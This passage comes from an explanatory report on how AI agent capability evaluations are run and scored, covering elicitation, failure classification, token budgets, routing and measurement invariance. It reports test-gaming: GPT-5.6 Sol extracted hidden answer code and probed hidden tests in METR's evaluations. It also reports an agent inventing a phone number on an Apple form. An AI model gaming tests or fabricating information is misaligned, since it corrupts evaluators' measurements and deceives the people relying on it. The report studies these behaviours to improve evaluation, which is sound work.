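The evaluator then runs the agent on a *development set*, a group of tasks reserved for practice, and works on the most important causes of failure. The evaluator stops when no easily fixable failures remain and they have dealt with either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the top five.

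Finally, the evaluator runs the agent on a separate test set and sorts the failures into three types. Suppose the task is to repair a program that crashes:

- *Spurious*: the agent submits its repair without running it, although it has plenty of tokens left. A reminder in the scaffold would fix this on almost any task. The evaluator can add the reminder and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the agent continue from that point, or simply count the run as a success.
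- *Real*: the agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept, and nobody knows an obvious fix. The evaluator should have tried to improve this on the development set, but a failure on the test set stands.
- *Tradeoff*: the agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would rescue this task but might cause careless mistakes on others. The evaluator can either patch such failures wherever they occur, or look for a reasonable compromise on the development set and let the remaining test failures stand.

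These choices can change the score a lot. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 test tasks, and of its 50 failures, 12 are spurious, 8 are tradeoffs and 30 are real. If the evaluator repairs the spurious failures and half of the reruns succeed, the score is 56. If the evaluator instead counts all 12 spurious failures as successes, the score is 62, and if the evaluator also counts the 8 tradeoffs as successes, it is 70. METR's guidelines permit all three scores, so a reader needs to know which options the evaluator chose.

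In deciding which failures are spurious, an evaluator also decides which demands belong to the skill. If the evaluator treats a refusal as spurious, willingness to help becomes an additional demand, one the task makes but the test doesn't target, like familiarity with the interface in SimCityEDU. Understanding a concept becomes part of what the test targets when the evaluator counts conceptual mistakes in the score.

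METR distinguishes spurious failures from real ones mainly by asking how easily someone could fix them. A failure is spurious if the model doesn't know today's date, since one line in every prompt would fix it, but real if the model lacks a fact that only one task requires. Consistently underestimating how many tokens a plan will need also suggests a spurious failure, while erring in both directions suggests a real one, because a consistent error is easier to train away.

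A "real" failure doesn't always mean that the weights lack an ability. METR also counts a failure as real if the tools that would prevent it would take a lot of work to build, so the failure could be reclassified as spurious once someone has built them. Sorting failures this way also doesn't suit every claim, since refusals should still count as failures in a test of a product.

METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with this scheme and had not "experimentally confirmed that the different types of failures mentioned are natural clusters". It also warned that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious. They may underestimate it if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure.

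Under METR's precautions, evaluators should explain why each unsuccessful run failed, so that a third party can use the *transcripts*, the full records of what the agent did, to check how they sorted the failures. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to make such an improvement, which would test the declaration much better than a reviewer could.

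### How much the work can gain

METR tried to measure these gains on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions with web access. The base version of GPT-4 succeeded on about 5%, even with a worked demonstration in its prompt. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools, improved the prompts and used the reward model, and the success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

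OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, from 5% to 30%, roughly as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. But post-training changes the weights, so the two scores belong to different sets of weights from the same base model. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once someone has competently trained it to act as an agent.

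The size of both gains is uncertain. METR chose tasks on which agents of that generation would have partial success, which may exaggerate the differences between them. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% is probably too low. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and full access to the weights might have allowed more improvement. Careless elicitation can also lower the score. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

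*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, cites METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than changing the model version. If the citation refers to this experiment, it overstates the result, because METR found that the two effects were comparable and that its own improvements had a much smaller effect. *Frontier Lag* argues more convincingly that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

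*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, cites research with a larger estimate, in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* introduced a measure of this kind, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model with a new tool performs as well as a model trained with ten times the computation but without the tool, the gain is 10. The measure puts very different improvements on one scale, but a large gain on one kind of task doesn't imply a large gain on another.

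### Checking the transcripts and avoiding overfitting

UK AISI uses a checklist for its elicitation experiments. Researchers choose a baseline, decide what kind of analysis to do and run a pilot. They look for egregious failures, check that the agent can use its tools, and try prompting techniques that might help. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats its advice on the more intuitive parts as provisional.

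UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows why evaluators need to look for egregious failures. UK AISI ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each and analysed all 6,390 transcripts. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. It often entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model could have solved the tasks it refused. Two other models barely used their reasoning phase, although UK AISI had set reasoning effort to "high".

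Finding such problems is only the first step in elicitation. UK AISI notes that its analysis doesn't show which of them a different prompt or scaffold would fix. To find out, an evaluator would have to change the prompt or scaffold and rerun the tasks.

Each round of repairs also risks *overfitting*, in which the changes suit the development set but not other tasks of the same kind. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. It suggests testing a less tuned agent as well. If the tuned agent scores 75% on the development set and 50% on the test set, while an earlier version scores 55% on the test set, the later tuning has probably made the agent worse in general.

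More recent guidance is stricter about separating the data. In January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, announced a draft set of practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Building on that draft, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adopted UK AISI's three-way split, which reserves two to five items for manual exploration in addition to the tuning and final sets. The Network also wants evaluators to record what they changed at each iteration, why, and how the results changed, including for settings they later discarded.

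The Network reserves the final set until tuning is finished, whereas METR lets evaluators read the test transcripts and fix spurious failures. METR's approach avoids counting a crashed server as the model's failure, but it gives evaluators more discretion, nearly all of which raises the score. METR explicitly says that evaluators should not use exclusions and reruns to lower the total. That bias is defensible in a test for danger, where missing a capability is the more serious mistake, but it would give a customer comparing products an inflated figure.

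### Successes that may not count

Scores can also be too high. An agent may have memorised the solution during training, or a bug in the scorer may reward a wrong answer. METR's 2024 guidelines require stronger evidence for discarding these successes than for repairing failures, because a developer that wants its model to look safe could call inconvenient successes spurious. Evaluators need specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim passages from a known solution, before they exclude a task. They can alter and rerun a task only if it has a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that it has become much easier.

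In June 2026, METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

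The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks. The choice of figure also changes how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

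Counting cheating as failure suits a claim about how often the model completes a task within the rules. It may be too harsh for a claim about what the weights can do, since a model that steals an answer might have been able to work it out. On Harding and Sharadin's account, such a run is not an attempt at the task, so the evaluator should discard it. But discarding these runs for GPT-5.6 Sol left too little evidence about long tasks.

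METR believes that elicitation, including the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, can also affect how often a model cheats. Closing the loopholes, clarifying the rules and rerunning the affected tasks would give better evidence of what the model can do without cheating than any of the three figures.

### Human help during a run

Evaluators can also remove an obstacle while the agent is working. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for long tasks in real settings, where an agent may run into a login check or a broken service unrelated to the skill being tested. In *open-world evaluations*, researchers run a few such tasks, help the agent past these obstacles and study the transcripts closely.

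In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The app appeared in the store after five human interventions. The researchers judged four of these unavoidable, because Apple required a person to act or because part of OpenClaw crashed. They attributed the other to the agent, which couldn't find login credentials it had received earlier.

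Both judgements depend on what the examinee is. The OpenClaw crash is an outside fault if the examinee is the model alone, but a failure of the examinee's own software if the examinee includes OpenClaw. Kapoor and colleagues say that classifying the crash is a judgement call. They also regard the lost credentials as a problem of memory management, not a gap in capability, because the agent recovered once someone prompted it. Under METR's guidelines, losing the credentials would probably count as a real failure, because difficulty in using earlier information is on their list of real failures.

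The promise of help can also affect the agent's behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking, and the researchers suspect that their instructions encouraged this. Apple still approved the app, which had a sound switch that did nothing. The result "published with one avoidable intervention" is therefore accurate but gives little information about the quality of the work, and a single run isn't enough to estimate how often the agent would succeed.

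### Matching effort across models

Putting equal effort into finding each model's best performance is difficult. METR did most of its 2024 elicitation work on GPT-4 and applied the same techniques to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have overstated the performance gap between the two models. The difference in effort between products and research projects may be larger. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that Claude Code's scaffold has received at least ten times as many person-hours as the one for Vending Bench, a test in which a model runs a small business.

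Giving each model the same number of hours is simple but does little to equalise elicitation. An evaluator who has used one developer's models for years already knows which prompts and tools suit them, so a new model from that developer benefits from the earlier work. Developers may also help evaluators. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an evaluator without such a guide might need days to find the same settings.

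Another approach is to keep working on each model until further changes stop helping. This can compensate for knowing some models better than others, although an evaluator who knows a model badly may run out of ideas early and mistake that for the model's limit. Asking each developer to tune its own model brings in the most knowledge, but it favors whichever developer puts the most resources into tuning.

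For dangerous capabilities, the relevant level of effort is what an attacker could put in, which may differ between models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to extrapolate its elicitation resources to those of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers approve, but want the developer to say what resources it assumes and how much computation it uses for fine-tuning. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the effort was enough.

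A single total doesn't describe elicitation effort well. Kapoor and colleagues' app cost about $1,000 in inference, of which some $975 went on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Elicitation took about eight person-hours and $50 of setup, plus two dry runs. A useful report would list the hours, iterations and money that went into elicitation separately from the inference budget, along with who did the work, what help the developer gave and which existing scaffold the evaluators started from.

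UK AISI points out that a pass rate doesn't show how much each further unit of engineering effort would raise it. Evaluators could show this by reporting scores at several stages of the work. Suppose one model scores 40% at the start, 54% after 10 hours and 55% after 40, while another scores 40%, 47% and 55% at the same points. The second model was improving faster when the work stopped, so its 55% is more likely to be an underestimate. Evaluators should measure these scores on tasks that aren't used for tuning, because a rising score on the development set could be due to overfitting.

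## How much computation the model may spend on a task

After elicitation, the evaluator still has to decide how long the model may work on each task. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks when the scaffold stops it after 1 million tokens might solve 55 with 10 million. If the inference budget B counts as part of the examinee, these are two examinees with the same weights and scaffold, and either score alone says little about the other. The evaluator can instead report a curve:

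G(B) = average score of the model and scaffold with budget B

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines such a curve for the whole inference system, including the rules for stopping and for choosing a final answer, and notes that the curve doesn't have to rise. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it fell. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks involving everyday apps, but 55 when it could use up to four times as many tokens and had to review its own progress every two steps.

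### An experiment with large budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of how frontier models' scores change with their compute budget. They tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks: TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations, scored against criteria that doctors wrote).

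All six models used the same ReAct scaffold, which summarised earlier turns when the conversation grew long. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In one condition, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other, it received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition.

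The researchers also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted the first, a set of 71 short hacking challenges. Five models had attempted the second, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Some of these models were not among the six in the main experiment, and all of them had received feedback.

The budget counts all the tokens the model reads or writes, including the conversation it rereads at every step. Fifty steps with an average context of 20,000 tokens use a million tokens, even if the model writes very little.

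### The cumulative success curve

McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. If run i reached its best score s_i after κ_i tokens, its curve is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The *cumulative success curve* is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. Suppose five runs at a task each have a budget of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.5, 2 and 6 million tokens, and two never do. The curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 10 million. Unlike G(B), this curve can't fall, because a run that has succeeded still counts as a success whatever the agent submits later.

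One set of long runs therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget, which saves a lot of money. But this assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. An agent told it had only 1 million tokens might skip some checks and finish in time.

Current models may not be very good at such planning. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed the runs of five models in four environments and asked the models at each step how much more they would need to spend. In every environment, every model underestimated this amount more often than it overestimated it. If a claim is about working within a limit, the evaluator should therefore tell the model its limit and test it separately at each budget.

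To find out whether a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 57% at 5 million tokens to 60% at 10 million, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10. They treat a curve as nearly flat if the slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

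That threshold is strict for a small benchmark. The FrontierMath set has only 12 tasks, so each model has 60 runs in each feedback condition. One run that succeeds in the second half of its budget adds 1.7 points and puts the slope at about 5.5. One run can therefore determine whether a model still seems to be improving on FrontierMath.

### What the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark's typical published budget with their own, averaging over the models and both feedback conditions. Where published budgets vary, they measured the gain over the largest one. The last column below shows the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

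| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

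The two large gains have spreads almost as large as the gains, so the average gain poorly predicts the gain for any one model. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points is also equivalent to less than one and a half tasks.

TerminalBench seems to gain little, but its budget grew by only about a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget was nearly as large as FrontierMath's, though this comparison is rough because McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate TerminalBench's typical budget from a time limit. HealthBench is a much clearer case of a flat curve, since its budget grew more than 600-fold.

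The gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that UK AISI found success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are smaller because they start from the largest budgets in common use.

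### Scores that stop too early

McFadyen and colleagues describe some fixed-budget scores as *budget-censored*, meaning that the evaluator took the score while the curve of score against budget was still rising. The term comes from statistics. If a medical trial ends while a patient is alive, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Similarly, an agent that runs out of tokens might have succeeded a little later or might never have succeeded, so the score is a lower bound.

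By their threshold, the curve was still rising at the cap for all six models on TerminalBench, all ten on the hacking challenges and three of the five on The Last Ones. It was flat for every model on HealthBench. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

The reasons runs ended help explain this. Among runs that received feedback and never found a correct answer, 39% of those on TerminalBench had used up their tokens, compared with 14% or less on the other four benchmarks. Nearly all the remaining runs ended because another model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. More tokens would not have helped those runs under the same rules, although a different scaffold might have.

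Censoring does most damage to claims about long tasks. UK AISI points out that these tasks run out of tokens first, while short ones still get a full attempt. For example, The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A good way to look for censoring is to raise the token budget and see whether the result changes. When METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Code, the time horizon barely changed.

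Curves can also flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet probably lacked the ability to get further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

### Resubmitting answers, with and without feedback

A budget includes the number of answers an agent may submit as well as a token limit, but evaluators often leave out the number of answers. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not say how many submissions a run allowed.

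Allowing more than one submission raised the share of successful runs on every benchmark in the main experiment, by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. This feedback had a smaller but still significant benefit on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

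Feedback can help an agent by prompting it to keep looking when its answer is wrong and stopping it from changing an answer that is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it also lets the agent rule out answers one at a time. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent with enough submissions could try every option.

Whether a model with feedback is the same examinee depends on where the feedback comes from. A programmer's agent can run the project's tests, so a score with feedback may describe it well. Someone who asks a new chemistry question has no answer key, so the score with feedback describes a model combined with a perfect checker that this person won't have. The weights are the same in both conditions, but a claim about unaided work needs the score without feedback.

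Even without the feedback, the agent still gets some help from the answer key, because McFadyen and colleagues' main analysis gives a run full credit in both conditions if any of its submissions is correct. Suppose an agent submits 12, then 15, then 18, and the right answer is 15. It gets full marks under this rule, but it would get none if only its first or last answer counted, and a user who took the last answer would get the wrong one.

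When McFadyen and colleagues credited only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Results on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because agents that found a correct repair kept it. Crediting any correct submission is appropriate for claims about whether an agent can find a correct answer, but the last submission is better evidence of what it will deliver.

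Yang and colleagues measure the two parts separately. In one of their set-ups, a model writes three answers and then chooses one. Let O mean that at least one answer is correct, and S that the chosen answer is correct:

P(S) = P(O) × P(S | O)

GLM-5 wrote several programs for each of 100 programming tasks and then chose one to submit. It wrote at least one correct program for 88 tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the 33 tasks where it had a correct program but didn't submit one, it failed to return a valid choice. When the researchers instead selected the program that passed the most of the task's public examples, the same programs gave 87 correct submissions. When extra computation is spent on writing several answers, a low score can therefore come from the step that picks one, even if the model has already solved the problem.

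### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can spend 10 million tokens on one run or on ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by calculating pass@k at a fixed total, so that each of k runs gets B/k tokens. These are the average results at each benchmark's full budget:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
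| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Splitting a token budget across several short runs helps most when a task needs little preparation. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took 23 to 30 million tokens, because an agent has to read a lot of code before it can repair anything. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

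As with any pass@k score, someone has to recognise which of the ten answers is right. A further problem with HealthBench is that the language model marking the answers makes large errors in both directions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average, but pass@10 keeps the best of ten runs, so one mark that is too high is enough for a success, while one that is too low rarely matters. Some of HealthBench's 28-point gain may therefore come from marking errors. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is much more reliable, because its marker accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger judges.

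Hariri and colleagues object to treating these methods as different amounts of a single "budget". They distinguish between extending one line of work, choosing among finished answers, and searching among unfinished ones, and they want evaluators to specify the procedure as well as the amount of computation it uses. A budget of "10 million tokens" does not define an examinee unless the evaluator also states how many runs share the tokens and how those runs produce the final answer.

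### Comparing older and newer models

A fixed budget can also misrepresent progress. In an invented example, an older model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 33% with 10 million, while a newer one scores 35% and 55%. Progress is 5 points at the smaller budget and 22 at the larger. An evaluator who tested the older model with 1 million tokens and the newer one with 10 million would report 25 points, and part of that gain would come from the larger budget.

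McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, with HealthBench the main exception. They looked separately at which tasks a model could solve at least twice, how reliably it solved them and how many tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the five main ones and the hacking challenges) and were more reliable on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. A small budget can therefore hide much of the improvement, especially on hard tasks.

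In principle, a low cap could also exaggerate progress. Newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, so an older model might get nothing done under a low cap but catch up under a higher one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, which would reveal either pattern.

A larger budget doesn't help distinguish between models if the tasks are too easy. UK AISI tracks progress on its short cybersecurity tasks with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks even at that budget, so measuring the difference between them would require harder tasks.

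Models that use the same number of tokens can also differ in cost. On 60 mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues let DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, write three answers and choose one. It solved 52, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 by answering once, at $0.103 per problem. During DeepSeek's off-peak hours, when its prices are about half as high, Flash would have been cheaper. A customer should compare models at matched cost, while a researcher studying how efficiently models reason may prefer matched tokens.

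### A pool of models with a perfect selector

If extra attempts can count as part of the examinee, extra models can too, in principle. The examinee in *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a pool of 21 language models with a selector that always makes the best choice. All the authors are affiliated with Martian, a company that sells software for routing questions to different models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that routing could bring large gains.

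They ran each model ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and studied two selectors. The first knows every model's true chance of success on each question and sends the question to the model with the best chance. The second sees the finished answers and always recognises a correct one. If p_l is the chance that model l answers a question correctly, the pool's chance of success with each selector is

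choosing a model beforehand: max over l of p_l

choosing an answer afterwards: 1 − Π_l (1 − p_l)^k

where k is the number of attempts by each model. Compared with the best single model on each benchmark, the first selector cut errors by 54% on average, and the second cut them by 82% with ten attempts per model.

These percentages make the gains look larger than they are. Each is an average of 16 separate reductions in error, so a rise in accuracy from 97.4% to 99.5% on an easy programming benchmark counts as a reduction of about 80%. With the first selector, average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which cuts average error by about 36%. Fowler and colleagues present their comparisons as matched in cost, but the 82% comes from asking all 21 models ten times, which by their own figures raised the average cost from $0.17 to $9.34.

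The second formula also gives high scores to pools of weak models. If each of 21 models has a 5% chance of answering a question and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 66% with one attempt each and almost 100% with ten, even though no single model can reliably answer the question. Nearly all of the pool's apparent ability comes from the selector, which needs access to the right answer.

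No such selector exists for questions in general. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a perfect judge that costs nothing, and that their frontier "is not a deployment strategy". Real routers do far worse. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods and found that several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the benchmark's average scores as 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect selector. The best router achieved about a sixth of the possible gain over the best single model.

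*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods and found that many levelled off at about the same accuracy, far below that of a perfect router. It suggests that routers learn which models are good in general but can't predict which one will succeed on a particular hard question, because they have to choose before any model has tried it.

Choosing among answers afterwards can work much better when there is something to check them against. In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, five models each wrote three programs per task, and 457 of the 500 sets contained a correct program. Picking the program that passed the most public examples gave a correct submission in 453 cases. In programming, a group of attempts with a real selector can therefore be a sensible examinee, and its score can come close to a perfect selector's. For questions without such a check, the perfect selector's score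 is only an upper limit on the score of any system built from the same models and attempts.

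## Whether scores mean the same across formats, scaffolds and budgets

Suppose a model scores 60% on a multiple-choice chemistry test and 45% when it has to write its own answers. An evaluator can correct for the difference if the second version is only harder, but no correction will make the scores comparable if it tests a different skill. The same problem arises when the evaluator changes the scaffold or the inference budget.

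### Equal ability, equal chances

A test has *measurement invariance* if examinees of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the condition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the answers, g for the group and F for the probability distribution. ξ (xi) is the trait the test should measure, like θ in the Rasch model. Anyone who already knows an examinee's ability therefore learns nothing more about its likely score from its group.

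Groups can still differ in ability when a test is invariant. Girls might score higher than boys on an invariant reading test because they read better. The test would not be invariant if girls and boys who read equally well had different chances of correctly answering questions on a passage about football.

To check for invariance, researchers often fit a simple model of each item:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

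The *intercept* α_i is the expected score on item i when ξ = 0, which usually means for an average examinee. The *loading* λ_i is how much that score rises with each unit of the trait, and ε_i is noise. If an essay question has an intercept of 5 and a loading of 2, an average pupil can expect 5 marks and a pupil one unit above average can expect 7. Researchers then check three levels in turn:

| Level | What has to be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
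|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | No scores yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other things in each group |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average scores |

According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, scores can't be compared between groups if even configural invariance fails, because the items may measure different things in each group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that when loadings are equal, one more unit of the trait means the same in every group.

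The groups may still have different starting points, or intercepts. If markers are harsher with one group, its intercept on the essay might be 3 instead of 5, so a mark of 5 in that group would reflect the same ability as a 7 in the other. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) therefore requires equal intercepts for a fair comparison of average marks.

*Differential item functioning* is the same problem in a single item. Examinees of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering the item correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes the uniform kind as a shift in the item's difficulty that is the same at every level of ability. In the Rasch model, the item then has a different difficulty parameter, b, for each group.

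### Paper and computer versions of a test

Most invariance studies compare groups of people, but an evaluator who changes the format, scaffold or budget tests the same weights under two conditions. This is more like giving the same test on paper and on a computer. Test designers call a score difference that comes from the medium a *mode effect*.

PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, moved from paper to computer in 2015. Germany's average science score fell from 524 points in 2012 to 509 in 2015, and the OECD average fell by 8 points. In *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data*, Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues (2020) asked how much of Germany's decline came from the changes to the test. In a 2014 field trial, PISA's organisers had randomly given students in the same school either the paper or the computer version. Items were harder on average on computer, and the size of the shift differed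 between items, so the intercepts changed. The loadings, which measure how sharply each item separates stronger from weaker students, hardly changed.

The organisers linked the paper and computer versions through the items whose difficulty had stayed the same, and gave each of the other items a separate difficulty in each version. This correction assumes that the switch to computer affected students in every country alike, which the international analysis did not check. Robitzsch and colleagues conclude that the switch could have severely affected the estimated trend. Comparing a new model in a new scaffold with an old model in an old scaffold has the same weakness.

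Whether people take a test on paper or on a computer often has little effect on their scores. *Web-based and mixed-mode cognitive large-scale assessments in higher education* reports that meta-analyses mostly find equivalent scores, although in one exception schoolchildren read faster on a screen but made more errors. Atalay Kabasakal and Gündüz (2026), in *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing*, compared the results of people who took both versions of a Turkish foreign-language examination. The versions differed by at most about 0.17 on the Rasch scale, enough to move a 50% chance of success to 54%. But the two versions had different questions and took place weeks apart, so the study could not check whether individual items had shifted in difficulty.

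Evaluators of AI can avoid both problems by giving the same weights the same questions in both conditions and starting each run afresh, so that nothing carries over from earlier runs. Ability is then the same in both conditions by definition, so any difference in scores beyond chance must come from the conditions.

That reasoning depends on treating the weights as the examinee. An invariance test can detect when some items shift more than others. But when all items shift equally, the evaluator's choice of examinee determines whether the test counts as easier or the examinee as more able, as with the tool for running code.

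### Three ways a condition can change a test

If a format raises an item's difficulty from 0 to 1, the chance of success for a model with θ = 0 falls from 50% to 27%. How this changes scores on the whole test depends on which items and models the format affects.

Suppose first that every item becomes harder by 1 for every model. A model with θ = 1 falls from 73% to 50%, and one with θ = 0 falls from 50% to 27%. Their ranking stays the same, but a statement such as "this model solves half the tasks" no longer holds. An evaluator who knows the size of the shift can correct for it.

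Now suppose only some items shift in difficulty. Let half the test require recall and half calculation, with every item at b = 0. Model A has θ = 1 for recall and 0 for calculation, and model B has the reverse, so both score 61.6%. If a format that leaves no room for working raises the calculation items to b = 3, A scores 38.9% and B 31.0%. Both models now fail most of the calculation items, so the score mainly reflects recall, even though the questions are the same.

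Finally, the format may affect only some models. If it raises every item's difficulty by 2 for the stronger model (θ = 1) but not for the weaker one, the stronger model's score falls from 73% to 27% while the weaker model's stays at 50%. The ranking is then wrong as well, at least for a claim about the weights.

All three patterns could in principle arise from a format, a scaffold or a budget:

| | All items shift equally | Some items shift | Some models are affected |
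|---|---|---|---|
| Format | An awkward layout makes every question slightly harder | Removing the answer options hurts most on questions that models solve by elimination | One model has practised the format in training |
| Scaffold | A clumsy tool adds the same difficulty to every task | Deleting old messages hurts only tasks that depend on them | One developer trained its model with this scaffold |
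| Budget | A lower cap makes every task equally harder | Long tasks run out of tokens and short ones do not | A model that reasons at length runs out sooner |

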